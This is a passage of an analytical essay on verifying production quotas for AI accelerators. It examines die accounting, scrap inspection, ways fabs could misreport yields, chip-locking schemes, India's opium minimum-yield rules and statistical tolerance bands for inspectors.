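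Packaged accelerators are easier to count, because they are bulky and each can have a serial number. Scher and colleagues want countries to keep a register of the chips in all but the smallest clusters, with serial numbers where available, and update it at least every 90 days. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a global registry that would record each chipmaker's production volumes, technical specifications and sales. Inspectors also need access to the packaging plant if it belongs to another company or is in another country.

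Inspectors can also estimate output from deliveries of high-bandwidth memory. If each accelerator uses six stacks, 250,000 accelerators need 1.5 million stacks, and another 2,500 need 15,000 more. But packaging losses make this estimate less accurate. Suppose the plant starts 312,500 packages and the inspector believes that 80% succeed when the true figure is 81%. The inspector will miss about 3,100 accelerators, even with perfect records of the memory deliveries.

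Checking a random sample of chips from a register of serial numbers can reveal diversion, but not secret overproduction. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests that random audits of a chip register would probably be enough to detect diversion, because a data centre for frontier training needs so many chips. For example, if 1% of the registered chips have disappeared, an inspector who asks to see 300 chosen at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. But if a fab secretly exceeds its quota, the extra chips were never on the register, so a sample drawn from it can't reveal them. To find them, the inspector has to start with chips found in the plant and check whether the register includes them.

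A quota on packaged accelerators also leaves out good dies that haven't been packaged. A company could stockpile these dies without breaking the quota, much as Huawei stockpiled dies from TSMC, and package them quickly if its government left the agreement.

The last option is a quota on total computing capacity, measured in H100-equivalents. This comes closest to what an agreement is meant to limit, but inspectors would need to do more than count chips correctly. The figures in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling, imply that one B200, a later Nvidia accelerator, is worth about 2.5 H100s. If 1% of a batch of 250,000 supposed H100s were B200s, the chip count would be right but the capacity calculated from it would be 1.5% too low. Inspectors would therefore have to check specifications on a sample of chips, and confirm that a chip sold as a slower grade can't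 be restored to full speed. The agreement would also need one definition of the unit, since the MIRI draft starts from 16-bit operations, while Epoch AI compares chips by their speed at 8-bit operations.

The stage at which inspectors count determines whether the hypothetical fab breaks its quota when its yield rises. In the table, the fab starts 8,150 wafers, its yield rises from 48.7% to 51.9%, and it loses no chips in packaging.

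| Quota applies to | Limit per quarter | Result of the higher yield |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer starts | 8,150 wafers | About 266,700 chips, and no breach |
| Good dies | 250,000 dies | About 266,700 dies, 6.7% over the quota |
| Packaged accelerators | 250,000 accelerators | No breach if the fab stores 16,700 dies |
| Computing capacity | 250,000 H100-equivalents | No breach if the fab sells a quarter of the chips as the slower H100 |

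### The account of dies

None of these counts shows by itself whether a fab has hidden some of its output. For that, inspectors need an account that follows every die from the moment its wafer enters production:

dies entered = good dies + scrapped dies + increase in dies in process + samples and engineering material + unexplained difference

Samples and engineering material are wafers that the fab uses to adjust its machines, cuts up for analysis, or sends to customers for trials. Dies in process are those still on the line, and the account includes the change in their number over the quarter.

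The earlier figure of 8,150 wafers included only those that reach the wafer test. Suppose the hypothetical fab starts 8,320, to allow for breakage, samples and a small increase in wafers still in process. Its account for the quarter might look like this.

| Entry | Wafers | Dies |
|---|---|---|
| Entered production | 8,320 | 524,160 |
| Good dies | from 8,150 tested wafers | 250,000 |
| Dies that failed the wafer test | from the same 8,150 wafers | 263,450 |
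| Wafers broken or scrapped whole | 40 | 2,520 |
| Samples and engineering material | 50 | 3,150 |
| Increase in dies in process | 80 | 5,040 |
| Unexplained difference | | 0 |

The zero in the last row is very weak evidence of compliance if the fab supplied all the other figures. The fab can count its good dies, samples and dies on unfinished wafers, subtract them from the dies that entered, and report the remainder as scrap, so the account will balance whether or not it has hidden any chips. If it diverts 2,500 good dies and reports them as failures, the reported number of good dies falls by 2,500, scrap rises by 2,500 and the unexplained difference stays at zero.

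The account becomes a real check when the fab has to hand over its scrap. After a plant saws up a wafer, it picks out the good dies and can leave the failed ones on the backing film. An inspector can count the dies left behind, so a wafer with 63 positions and 32 remaining dies has supplied 31. If the fab in the table reported 263,450 failed dies but hands over only 260,950, then 2,500 are unaccounted for. A fab could still try to deceive the inspector, for example by substituting worthless silicon, but it would have to produce a physical object for each missing die.

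If the fab hands over its scrap, inspectors also don't need to know why a die failed. A working die in their custody can't be used to train a model, so it doesn't matter for the quota whether the fab's test was too strict. Inspectors therefore don't need the customer's test programme, and they avoid the systematic error that comes with using it. They would still learn the yield by comparing the number of failed dies with the total, so the agreement would have to keep the yield confidential. A quarter's failed dies weigh only about 390 kg.

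The other entries need checking too, and the dies in process are probably the hardest to check. If a wafer takes about three months to finish, roughly 8,000 are on the hypothetical fab's line at any moment. A 1% error in counting them would be 80 wafers, which would yield about 2,450 good dies, almost the whole overrun of 2,500. Inspectors would need to count unfinished lots at the end of every quarter or follow each lot through the plant. Fewer wafers are used as samples, but 50 of them could still contain about 1,500 working dies. An agreement could require the fab to return the samples or prove that it has destroyed them.

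Large unexplained differences between records already occur in the AI chip trade. According to reporting cited by Epoch AI, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia's own records of the company's sites covered servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000. That leaves a gap of about 50,000, or 37% of the imports. Epoch AI does not treat the gap as proof of smuggling, and its model allows for the possibility that none of these chips went to China. Explaining the gap would require finding the chips or learning why they were missing from Nvidia's records.

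### When a defective chip still counts

The MIRI draft's rule on defective chips would solve much of the scrap problem. Under Article V, broken, defective and surplus AI chips "continue to be treated as functional chips" until the Coalition Technical Body arranges certification of their destruction. Countries may destroy chips only under supervision and by an approved method, and each destruction must end with a certificate. Nobody may salvage or resell parts without permission. The details would go into an annex that has not yet been written.

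The article mainly covers gathering existing chips into monitored data centres, so the rule applies most naturally to accelerators that worked and then broke down. It doesn't specify whether a die that fails its first test already counts as an AI chip. If it does, the hypothetical fab would be counted as having 513,450 functional chips, more than twice its quota, until inspectors certified that the 263,450 failures had been destroyed. The article also requires 14 days' notice and approval before anyone moves AI chips, which would slow the transfer of scrap from the fab to a separate destruction plant. A quota would need its own version of the rule, which might count failed dies separately and set a deadline for destroying them.

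Even so, the principle suits a production quota well. The fab could no longer reduce its reported output by declaring dies defective, because it would get credit only for dies destroyed under supervision. An honest fab could also correct an accidental overrun this way. If it ended the quarter with 252,500 good dies, it could have 2,500 of them destroyed and meet its quota, though it would lose the money it spent making them. The coalition would not need to decide whether the overrun was deliberate.

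Destruction needs supervision, since a plant could claim to have melted chips it had kept. Baker proposes that inspectors attend and that cameras cover the site. Alternatively, he suggests that owners store old chips for a required period, until they are obsolete or unusable. Storage would preserve the evidence if the fab and the inspectors later disagreed about a count. But a government that decided to leave the agreement could take the stored scrap, and some failed dies might work with their faulty blocks switched off. Destruction therefore seems safer, perhaps after inspectors have set aside a small sample under seal.

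### Estimates from outside the fab

Without access to the fab, analysts have to infer output from machinery, sales, power use and what people say. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests that facts such as a plant's floor area or its number of lithography machines could set an upper bound on its production. Such a bound would expose a fab that claimed to make a tenth of what its machines could handle, but it could not reveal an extra 1%, because the bound doesn't depend on yield.

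Estimates of chip quantities can be very uncertain. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025, but 90% of its simulated outcomes fall between 290,000 and 1.6 million, a more than fivefold range.

The study reaches this range in two ways. The first starts from the roughly 282,000 H100-equivalents that indictments and press investigations allege were diverted, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China by the volume each might sell. Most of the uncertainty in the first method comes from the share of smuggling that becomes public, which Epoch AI puts between 10% and 80%. With no other adjustment, the known cases would imply about 350,000 H100-equivalents at a detection rate of 80% and 2.8 million at 10%. The median estimate of 25% is based partly on detection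 rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, because nobody has measured the rate for chips.

Other estimates give similar results, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk, a publication about China and technology, arrived at 452,000 H100-equivalents by building on earlier work from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and Epoch AI used parts of the same work. The gap between the two estimates also depends on the unit. Epoch AI's central estimate is 23% higher than ChinaTalk's in number of chips and 47% higher in H100-equivalents, mainly because it assumes more of the chips were newer models.

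Huawei's case suggests that a manufacturer's output is difficult to estimate, though it should be easier than estimating smuggling, because smugglers try not to be counted. Estimates of Huawei's 2025 production by the news agency Bloomberg and the research firm SemiAnalysis, which published the forecast by Patel and colleagues, differ by 50%. At the hypothetical fab, a 50% difference would be 125,000 chips, or fifty times the overrun of 2,500. Even an estimate accurate to 5% could be off by 12,500 chips.

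Part of the gap between such estimates may come from what analysts count. Patel and colleagues expected the memory shortage to prevent many of SMIC's dies from being made into finished accelerators in 2025, so a correct count of dies could differ from a correct count of finished accelerators by more than 80%.

Chips are no easier to trace after they leave the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI linked 15.7 million of an estimated 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million (22%), about 1.1 million belong to owners in China and the rest to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown ones. The data centres Epoch AI has identified hold 15% of the total, although it looked only for large ones.

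Outside observation works much better for confirming a complete stop than for checking a quota. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* suggests that satellite images and electricity monitoring could confirm that a fab has shut down. But a fab making 252,500 chips looks the same from above as one making 250,000, so checking a quota to within a few per cent requires inspectors inside the plant.

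There are few enough plants to inspect. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that fewer than 20 facilities fabricate the most advanced AI chips, and it describes monitoring them with inspectors, cameras and employee interviews. Most of the chips come from Taiwan, which would probably not be a full party to an agreement led by the United States and China. Scher and colleagues point to nuclear inspections as a precedent. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it admits inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States.

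## How extra chips can be hidden behind reported losses

Even inspectors inside a plant rely largely on the fab's own records. To hide extra chips, a fab must make those records balance by entering the missing dies as something other than good dies. Only a few categories in the records allow this, and each kind of false entry leaves different evidence.

### False entries and the checks that expose them

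Nuclear inspectors have the same problem at plants that extract plutonium from spent fuel. *Integrated International Safeguards Concepts for Fuel Reprocessing* (Hakkila, Gutmacher and colleagues, 1981), a study from the American laboratories Los Alamos and Sandia, sorts false records by which part of the plant's material balance they alter. An operator can understate what enters the plant, overstate what leaves it, or overstate what is still inside. Wafer starts are fairly easy to count, so most of a chip fab's opportunities to falsify records would be in output and losses. The table shows what it would take to hide 2,500 chips in one quarter at the hypothetical fab.

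| False entry | Effect on the records | What hides 2,500 chips | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good dies recorded as scrap | Too few good dies, too much scrap | About 1% more reported failures | Inspectors collect and count the failed dies |
| Grades understated | Right number of chips, too little computing capacity | 10,000 full-speed chips reported as the slower H100 | Speed tests on a random sample |
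| Production wafers recorded as engineering wafers | Too many samples | About 80 wafers | The fab returns the samples or destroys them under supervision |
| Packaging losses overstated | Too few finished accelerators | A success rate of 80.0% reported instead of 80.8% | Inspectors collect failed packages and compare memory deliveries |
| Low yield declared when the quota is set | Too generous a limit on wafers | A yield of 48.2% declared instead of 48.7% | Past test records and regular revision |

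Collecting the scrap works only if the dies in it are real, but inspectors could find substitutes by examining a random sample. If n of the scrapped dies are fakes and inspectors examine a share p of the scrap, the chance of finding at least one fake is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With 2,500 fakes, examining 0.2% of the scrap, or about 530 dies, gives a 99% chance. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which discusses how rival states could jointly oversee the production of security chips, likewise suggests doing expensive checks on a random subset. It also proposes sending chips from each production line to randomly chosen test sites, which under a quota would make it harder for a fab to arrange false results with a particular tester.

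Understated grades are harder to notice because no die is missing. Suppose a fab makes 252,500 full-speed chips but reports 10,000 of them as the slower PCIe version, each counted as 0.75 H100-equivalents. The declared total is then exactly 250,000 H100-equivalents. Testing a small random sample would expose this. If one in five of the chips declared as slow were really fast, a sample of 20 would include at least one fast chip 99% of the time. But a manufacturer might have an honest reason to sell a good chip as a slower model, such as strong demand for the cheaper version. An agreement could avoid arguments about motive by counting each chip at the highest speed it can reach.

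Extra chips are easy to hide among engineering wafers because fabs need these wafers, and need more of them when they introduce a new process. Hakkila and colleagues assume an agreed ceiling on waste leaving plutonium plants, which limits how much an operator can hide by overstating the waste. A ceiling could also apply to engineering wafers, although the fab would still have to return the samples or prove that it had destroyed them.

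A fab could also claim to have unfinished wafers that don't exist. Hakkila and colleagues point out that this becomes more awkward with time, because the operator must report the nonexistent wafers again at every later count and add more with each further diversion. If the fab hid 80 wafers a quarter this way, it would have 320 nonexistent wafers on its books after a year, and one full count of the line would show that all of them were missing.

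Packaging losses are easier to check than scrap because a failed package is bulky and contains expensive memory. A plant that starts 312,500 packages and reports a success rate of 80% should have 62,500 failures to hand over. If the true rate was 80.8%, it would have only 60,000. Inspectors can also compare the fab's records with the packaging plant's, because any dies the fab declares as shipped must arrive there, but this comparison is weaker evidence if one company owns both plants.

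A fab that declares a falsely low yield at the outset never has to falsify a production record afterwards. Suppose the agreement converts a quota of 250,000 chips into a wafer limit and the fab claims a yield of 45%. It would be allowed about 8,820 wafers, which at its true yield of 48.7% would give about 270,000 good dies. The fab might also exaggerate how much its yield varies to get a wider tolerance band. Hakkila and colleagues describe the nuclear equivalent, in which an operator persuades inspectors that its instruments are less accurate than they are, and propose that inspectors take part in the programme that measures the errors. At a chip plant, inspectors would need several quarters of test records, and some retesting of their own, before anyone set the yield and tolerance figures.

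### Foundries that sell the surplus

Chip designers worried about understated yields long before anyone proposed a quota. Most of them own no factory and send their designs to a foundry, which makes chips for other companies. The foundry has the complete design and reports how many chips worked. *Comprehensive framework for protecting intellectual property in the semiconductor industry* (2023), a patent, warns that foundries can make extra chips "at practically zero cost by reporting a lower yield". Perez and Pagliarini (2020), in *A Survey on Split Manufacturing*, note that a foundry could sell this surplus on the grey market.

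Neither work measures how often this happens. Perez and Pagliarini cite a rise of almost 30% in European seizures of counterfeit electronics between 2011–2013 and 2014–2016, but counterfeits include recycled, relabelled and copied parts as well as extra chips. The research explains what a dishonest foundry could do, but offers little evidence that many foundries do it.

Serial numbers offer limited protection. *Hardware Metering* (Tehranipoor, 2018) explains that a foundry can put the same number on several chips, and that the owner is unlikely to come across two that match. If the hypothetical fab made 2,500 extra chips with copied numbers and all of its chips were in circulation, a random sample of 1,000 chips would have only about a 4% chance of containing a matching pair, although a sample of 10,000 would have a 98% chance. Some chips derive an identifier from tiny random differences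 in their silicon, which the foundry can't copy. This doesn't prevent overproduction, because the owner can recognise an unregistered chip only after getting hold of it.

Designers therefore proposed locking each chip until its designer supplies a key. In a 2008 scheme called EPIC, which Tehranipoor describes, extra logic gates make the circuit give wrong results unless they receive the right key. When a chip first powers up, it generates its own pair of cryptographic keys. The foundry sends the public key to the designer, who uses it to prepare an activation key that works only on that chip.

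This prevents copying, but a dishonest foundry can still overproduce. The foundry has to unlock each die before testing it, so it needs keys for bad dies as well as good ones. At the hypothetical fab, the designer would have to issue keys for all 513,450 dies that reach the wafer test. If the foundry then reported 247,500 good dies instead of 250,000, it would have 2,500 unlocked chips to sell. The designer could not detect this from the key requests, because they do not show whether a chip works.

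### Testing chips while they are locked

Contreras, Rahman and Tehranipoor (2013), in *Secure Split-Test for preventing IC piracy by untrusted foundry and assembly*, dealt with this by letting the designer decide which chips pass. Rahman, Forte and colleagues (2014), in *CSST*, give the steps for each die:

1. The die generates a random number, which the foundry sends to the designer.
2. The designer changes the number in a way that only it knows, encrypts the result and returns it as a test key.
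3. The foundry loads the test key and runs the tests. The die scrambles its answers, so the foundry can't tell whether they are correct.
4. The foundry sends the scrambled answers to the designer, who can interpret them and decides whether the die passes.
5. The packaging plant goes through the same steps with the packaged chip. If it passes again, the designer sends the key that unlocks it.

A foundry could still understate its yield by sending wrong answers for a good die, but the designer would then refuse to unlock that die. The foundry would gain nothing, because the chip wouldn't work.

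The drawback is that testing has to wait for the designer's keys, and the hypothetical fab would need one about every 15 seconds, day and night, for the wafer tests alone. Rahman and colleagues removed most of this delay in their version. Each die scrambles its test output with a random number that it generates and encrypts for the designer, so the foundry can test everything first and send the results together. The designer sends the packaging plant a new random number that changes the scrambling, so the plant can't resend old output without testing anything. *An On-Chip Dynamically Obfuscated Wrapper for Protecting Supply Chain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) extends the split test to protect the owners of licensed circuit designs as well.

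In *FORTIS* (Guin et al., 2016), the foundry instead tests the chips itself and receives the keys only afterwards. This makes testing harder, because a test compares a chip's output with the correct output, which can't be predicted without the key. The 2023 patent, which closely matches this scheme, connects each locking gate to a storage cell that the test program can set to any value. The foundry can therefore find the good chips without learning the key.

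Each chip then produces a signed request, encrypts it for the designer and includes a temporary key of its own. The designer checks that the request came from a real chip and returns the unlocking key, encrypted so that only that chip can read it. The foundry no longer needs keys for chips that failed, so it can't use a low yield to justify extra requests. It could still claim that some chips broke after activation, but thousands of such claims would be hard to believe.

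The strength of the lock itself is less certain. The patent cites earlier research showing that attackers could break any such lock if they could read and write the values stored inside the chip. According to the patent, modern chips counter this by compressing their test results, which hides the individual values. The inventors claim that the scheme resists all known attacks, but these designs mainly address pirates, who have fewer resources than a state.

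A register of chips can add to this protection. *ICtoken* (Balla, Zhao and Koushanfar, 2024) describes a shared ledger that records each chip's identity, owner, production stage and encrypted key. An unauthorised chip would have no entry, so a buyer who checked the ledger would notice. Each entry takes 714 bytes, so a quarter's output from the hypothetical fab would need less than 200 megabytes. The ledger also has a field for defective chips, and chips marked this way would need the same care as scrap.

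### When the designer shares in the gain

These locks protect a designer from its foundry. They work when the designer would lose money if extra chips reached the market and therefore refuses to activate them. Under a production quota, the designer may want the extra chips as much as the foundry does, because it can sell them too. It could then issue 252,500 keys and declare only 250,000 chips. The designer and the foundry may also answer to the same government, as Huawei and SMIC do, and that government could order both to cooperate.

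The patent deals with a similar conflict, in which a designer makes more chips than it reports to the companies that license circuit blocks to it. Each licensor puts its own lock on its block, and the blocks work only when every licensor has sent a key. A trusted circuit on the chip handles the key exchange, which is encrypted to hide its details from the designer.

An agreement could use the same structure and give one of the keys to its inspectors, who would activate no more than 250,000 chips a quarter. The fab would then gain no extra working chips by misreporting its yield. This would be a stronger control than counting scrap, but it would only cover new designs, and governments might refuse to buy accelerators that a foreign body has to switch on. The fab would also have the complete layout and could try to make a version without the lock. That would probably require new masks, so inspectors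 would have to check the masks or examine finished dies.

In split manufacturing, which Perez and Pagliarini survey, one foundry makes the transistors and the lowest layers of wiring, and another adds the remaining layers. The first foundry can't finish a chip by itself. Under a quota, the second would also provide an independent count of wafers, though it would add little if both plants were under the same government. Trials have produced chips with almost no faults and a performance loss of about 5%. But the two plants need compatible processes, and researchers disagree about how easily the first foundry could work out the missing connections.

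### Estimating yield without the fab's word

Without locks, inspectors have to judge whether the reported yield is believable. One way to do this is to use the fab's own wafer scans, which count particles and broken patterns. An inspector can estimate the defect density from these counts and calculate a yield with the negative binomial formula. At the hypothetical fab, the inspector would need to know the density to within about 1.6% to get the yield right to within 1%. Uncertainty about the cluster parameter adds more error, since a value of 2 gives a yield of 50.5% and a value of 4 gives 47.7%. Inspectors also don't know exactly which defects are fatal. This method would expose a fab that claimed a yield of 40%, since that would require a defect density about a third higher than the real one, but it would not expose a fab that hid 1% of its chips.

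Wafer maps, which record the dies that passed and failed on each wafer, help mainly against careless cheating. Real failures tend to cluster, so false ones scattered at random could in principle look different. But the pattern would probably be too faint to see, because the fab could hide 2,500 dies by falsifying only one on about every third wafer, and each wafer already has about 32 genuine failures. If the fab instead wrote off about 80 whole wafers, inspectors could ask what went wrong and compare the answer with the machines' records.

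Fabs also measure small test structures, often placed in the gaps between dies, to check properties such as transistor speed and leakage. If a fab blames a quarter's high losses on slow transistors, these measurements should show the same problem. The measurements reveal much less about random particles, so a fab that blames particles is harder to contradict.

Other chips made on the same process provide a more independent check, because they pass through the same machines and their customers count what they receive and have no reason to help hide accelerators. However, small chips are not very sensitive to defects. At the hypothetical fab's defect density, a 100 mm² chip would have a yield of 90.6%. If the accelerator's yield were really 1% lower, as the fab might claim, the small chip's yield would fall by only 0.14 percentage points, to about 90.5%. Inspectors would need to measure that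 difference and be sure that nothing else had caused it. A larger chip made on the same process would be a better guide, though its design might tolerate faults differently.

Memory suppliers' delivery records, which are kept outside the fab, give a rough count of the packages started. But memory left over from earlier quarters makes the count less accurate, and a fab could store extra dies without buying memory for them.

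Inspectors can combine several estimates of the number of good dies. Suppose the estimate from defect inspection has a standard deviation of 3%, the one from sister products 2% and the one from memory deliveries 1.25%. If their errors are independent, an average weighted toward the more accurate estimates has a standard deviation of about 1%, or 2,500 chips. This matches the accuracy assumed for the hypothetical inspector.

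In practice, the estimates would probably share some errors. Those from defect counts and sister products both depend on the yield formula, so a wrong cluster parameter would distort both. Inspectors could correct for this by comparing their past estimates with the fab's reported yields and looking for changes in the gap. But if the fab has understated its yield from the beginning, inspectors would mistake the hidden chips for a normal error in their method.

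### India's minimum yield for opium farmers

When officials can't measure a harvest well enough to prove that a producer is lying, they can require a minimum yield. India does this with opium poppies, which it licenses farmers to grow for medicine. According to the Department of Revenue's *Licensed Cultivation of Opium*, officers measure every field, and farmers must sell their entire opium crop to the Central Bureau of Narcotics at a price the government sets. A farmer could still keep some of the opium to sell illegally and blame a poor harvest. Farmers who deliver less than the minimum qualifying yield lose their eligibility for the same licence the next year.

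The department doesn't state the purpose of this condition, but it makes claiming a poor harvest a risky way to hide diversion, because a farmer who falls below the minimum loses the licence even if nobody proves diversion. The government originally set the minimum by the weight of opium. The 2009 rules lowered it from 56 to 53 kg per hectare in Madhya Pradesh and Rajasthan, according to a parliamentary answer from the Ministry of Finance. The minimum now applies to the morphine in the opium, so a farmer can't reach it by mixing in something else.

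The Free Press Journal's *MP's Mandsaur Opium Farmers Get Relief* reports that, under rules announced in October 2026, farmers who had delivered at least 4.4 kg of morphine per hectare could keep growing poppies for gum. Their next harvest must reach 5.9 kg per hectare, which raises the requirement for a standard 0.1-hectare plot from 440 to 590 grams. Amar Ujala's *अफीम नीति 2026-27* (2026) reports that farmers who delivered between 3 and 4.4 kg receive a plot half the size, on which they may not cut the pods to extract gum. Those who delivered less than 3 kg lose their gum licence. The ban on cutting pods makes diversion harder without anyone being accused, because a farmer who doesn't collect gum has none to sell.

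It is unclear how much diversion the rule prevents. A farmer with an excellent crop can still deliver the minimum and sell the rest. The government evidently still considers diversion a risk. Outlook Business' *Govt announces annual licensing policy for opium poppy cultivation* reports that in 2025 the government offered productive growers of uncut poppies a return to gum production, partly to reduce diversion.

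The harm to honest farmers is easier to see. In February 2026, growers around Bhilwara in Rajasthan feared that hail and rain would keep them below the minimum. LatestLY's *Rajasthan* describes one who resowed more than half of his plot after rain and was then spraying pesticides against a crop disease. Farmers there could apply in March for an official assessment of their crop. Legality Simplified's *Government Notifies Opium Cultivation Policy for 2025-26* reports that farmers who had to plough in their crops in earlier years could also remain eligible under the 2025–26 rules. This gives dishonest farmers another possible excuse, and Naidunia's *नई अफीम नीति जारी* (2026) reports special restrictions on farmers who repeatedly plough in their whole crop.

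The government had also warned that the 2025–26 harvest would have to reach 5.9 kg, but it then accepted 4.4 kg and postponed the higher minimum by a year. It also relaxed its terms for farmers who had lost their licences between 1998 and 2004, and about 10,500 of them became eligible again, some after 28 years (Gaur 2026, *28 साल बाद लहलहाएगी अफीम की फसल*). This doesn't prove that they had been honest, and members of parliament had lobbied for concessions. But losing a licence for decades is a very severe penalty for a low yield that hail may have caused.

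A minimum yield for the hypothetical fab would involve the same trade-off. If output could fall no more than 1% below the forecast, an honest fab would miss the minimum in about 37% of quarters. With a 6% margin, it would miss the minimum in about 2% of quarters, but a dishonest fab could hide 15,000 chips in an average quarter and still meet it. The crop assessment may be the more useful part of the Indian system. A fab with a fault could report it while the damaged wafers were still on the line, and inspectors could examine them before the fab scrapped them.

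## How wide the tolerance band should be

An inspector who compares an estimate with a fab's declaration faces much the same trade-off as the officials who set India's minimum yield. But an inspector's errors are easier to predict than hail damage, so the parties to an agreement can calculate in advance how often a given limit will lead to a wrong judgment.

### The test for a single quarter

Suppose the hypothetical fab declares 250,000 accelerators. The inspector's estimate has a standard deviation, σ, of 1%, or 2,500 chips. Assume that its errors follow a normal distribution and are as likely to be high as low. If the declaration is true, the gap between the estimate and the declaration is zero on average, so the inspector should ignore small gaps and raise an alarm at large ones. The tolerance band ends at a limit of k standard deviations. The false alarm probability is the chance that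 an honest fab exceeds this limit:

false alarm probability = 1 − Φ(k)

Φ(k) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity is less than k standard deviations above its mean. Φ(1.645) is 0.95, so a limit of 1.645 standard deviations, or about 4,100 chips, flags 5% of honest fabs.

A fab that hides x chips raises the average gap from zero to x without changing the spread. The chance of catching it is

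detection probability = Φ(x / σ − k)

If the fab hides 4,100 chips, it has a 50% chance of escaping detection, because the inspector's error is as likely to lower the estimate as to raise it. For a 95% chance of detection, the overrun has to exceed the limit by another 1.645 standard deviations, for a total of 3.29, or about 8,200 chips (3.3% of the quota). An overrun of 2,500 chips is only one standard deviation, so the chance of detecting it is Φ(1 − 1.645), or 26%.

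| Limit in standard deviations | Limit in chips | Honest fabs flagged | Chance of catching 2,500 extra chips | Chance of catching 5,000 | Overrun caught 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 84% | 98% | 4,100 |
| 1 | 2,500 | 16% | 50% | 84% | 6,600 |
| 1.645 | 4,100 | 5% | 26% | 64% | 8,200 |
| 2.33 | 5,800 | 1% | 9% | 37% | 9,900 |
| 3 | 7,500 | 0.1% | 2% | 16% | 11,600 |

Raising the limit reduces false alarms but increases the chance of missing a real overrun. OIML, the international organisation for measurements that have legal consequences, makes the same point in a guide on testing whether products meet their specifications. The right balance depends partly on how many plants the agreement covers. With 20 plants of this size, a 5% false alarm probability would produce one false alarm a quarter on average. A limit of three standard deviations would produce about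 one every nine years, but inspectors would then almost never notice an overrun of 2,500 chips.

Nuclear inspectors usually choose to have few false alarms. The IAEA, the international nuclear inspectorate, gives 1% as a typical false alarm probability in its glossary of inspection terms. *An Overview of Statistical Methods used in Nuclear Safeguards* (Burr, Bonner and colleagues) describes alarms at between two and three standard deviations. For detection, the IAEA plans its sampling to have a 20%, 50% or 90% chance of including an item with missing material, depending on how thorough the check should be. At the hypothetical fab, with a 1% false alarm probability, an overrun would have to reach 3.6 standard deviations, or about 9,000 chips, to have a 90% chance of detection. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005), the experts who proposed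 the agency's numerical goals in 1977 offered them as provisional guidelines for planning inspections. The parties to an AI chip agreement would also have to choose their own figures, because statistics can't determine how many false accusations are worth accepting to catch one cheat.

The false alarm probability is the chance that an honest fab is flagged, which is easy to confuse with the chance that a flagged fab is honest. Suppose the inspector initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the fab is hiding 2,500 chips. If the estimate then exceeds the limit of 1.645 standard deviations, the chance of cheating rises only to 37%, so the alarm is more likely to be false than true. With a limit of three standard deviations, alarms would be rarer, but one would still raise the chance only to 65%, because small overruns are hard to distinguish from chance variation.

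Better measurement is the only way to reduce both mistakes at once. To detect 2,500 extra chips 95% of the time while flagging 5% of honest fabs, the inspector would need a standard deviation of 2,500 / 3.29, or about 760 chips (0.3% of the quota). Reaching this accuracy by retesting wafers would take about 44% of the quarter's wafers, compared with 8% for an accuracy of about 1%. Counting the scrap would probably be cheaper, because it requires no testing.

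The inspector has to compare the estimate with the declaration as well as the quota. Suppose demand falls and the fab declares 240,000 chips but makes 250,000. Its output is within the quota, so comparing the estimate with the quota would raise no suspicion. But the gap between output and declaration is four standard deviations, and a limit of 1.645 standard deviations would catch it 99% of the time.

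### Who gets the benefit of the doubt

A limit above the declared figure protects the fab from being accused without clear evidence. OIML calls this "guarded rejection" and gives speeding tickets as an example. If a radar's readings have a standard deviation of 2% and the speed limit is 100 km/h, police who want to be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding should issue tickets only from about 107 km/h. For a fab with a quota of 250,000 and an inspector whose standard deviation is 1%, the same calculation gives a limit of about 258,000. Both results assume that the measurement is practically the only information available. An inspector who already has good reason to trust a fab would need a higher limit to be equally sure.

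An agreement could instead put the burden of proof on the fab. The international standard ISO 14253-1 does this for manufactured parts by requiring, as a default, that measurements fall at least two standard deviations inside the permitted range. Under this rule the inspector would certify the hypothetical fab only if its estimated output was 245,000 chips or fewer. A fab that made exactly its quota of 250,000 would fail 98% of the time. To pass in 19 quarters out of 20, it would have to make about 240,900 chips, or 3.6% less than its quota.

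Between these extremes, the inspector could accept any estimate up to 250,000. A fab exactly at its quota would then fail half the time. This rule ignores measurement uncertainty, a problem covered in an appendix to *LAB 48 Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023), guidance from UKAS, the UK's accreditation body for laboratories. OIML accepts such rules if the two sides first agree on a maximum uncertainty. In its example of checking a measuring instrument, two standard deviations may be no more than a third of the error the instrument is allowed to have. If the permitted error in a chip count were 2,500, the inspector would need a standard deviation of about 420 chips, a sixth of the 1% assumed here.

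Accusing a fab, and through it a government, is serious enough to justify guarded rejection. The opposite rule makes more sense when the fab asks for credit, for example for dies it has scrapped or lost, because the fab controls the evidence and would gain from keeping poor records if it got the benefit of the doubt.

American power plants already work under a rule like this. Plants in the federal sulphur dioxide trading programme must measure their emissions every hour and use substitute figures when a monitor fails. A plant whose monitor works at least 95% of the time may fill a short gap with the average of the hours before and after it. For a gap of more than 24 hours, it must use at least the 90th percentile of its last 720 valid hours. If the monitor works less than 80% of the time, the plant has to assume the highest concentration it could emit. Missing records therefore rarely help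 a plant, and can be very expensive if they are frequent.

Suppose the hypothetical fab loses the test records for one lot of 25 wafers, or 1,575 dies. At the average yield, 767 would be good. If the agreement assumed the 90th percentile of the fab's lot yields, it would count about 880 good dies, so the fab would lose roughly 110 chips from its quota. If it counted every die as good, the fab would lose about 800. The milder rule seems fair for an occasional accident and the harsher one for a fab that keeps losing records.

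### When an honest fab makes too many chips

The band discussed so far covers the inspector's measurement error but not the hypothetical fab's 3% forecast uncertainty. If its quota is a hard limit, the fab can avoid most overruns by aiming lower:

production target = quota / (1 + 1.645 × 0.03) = about 238,200 chips

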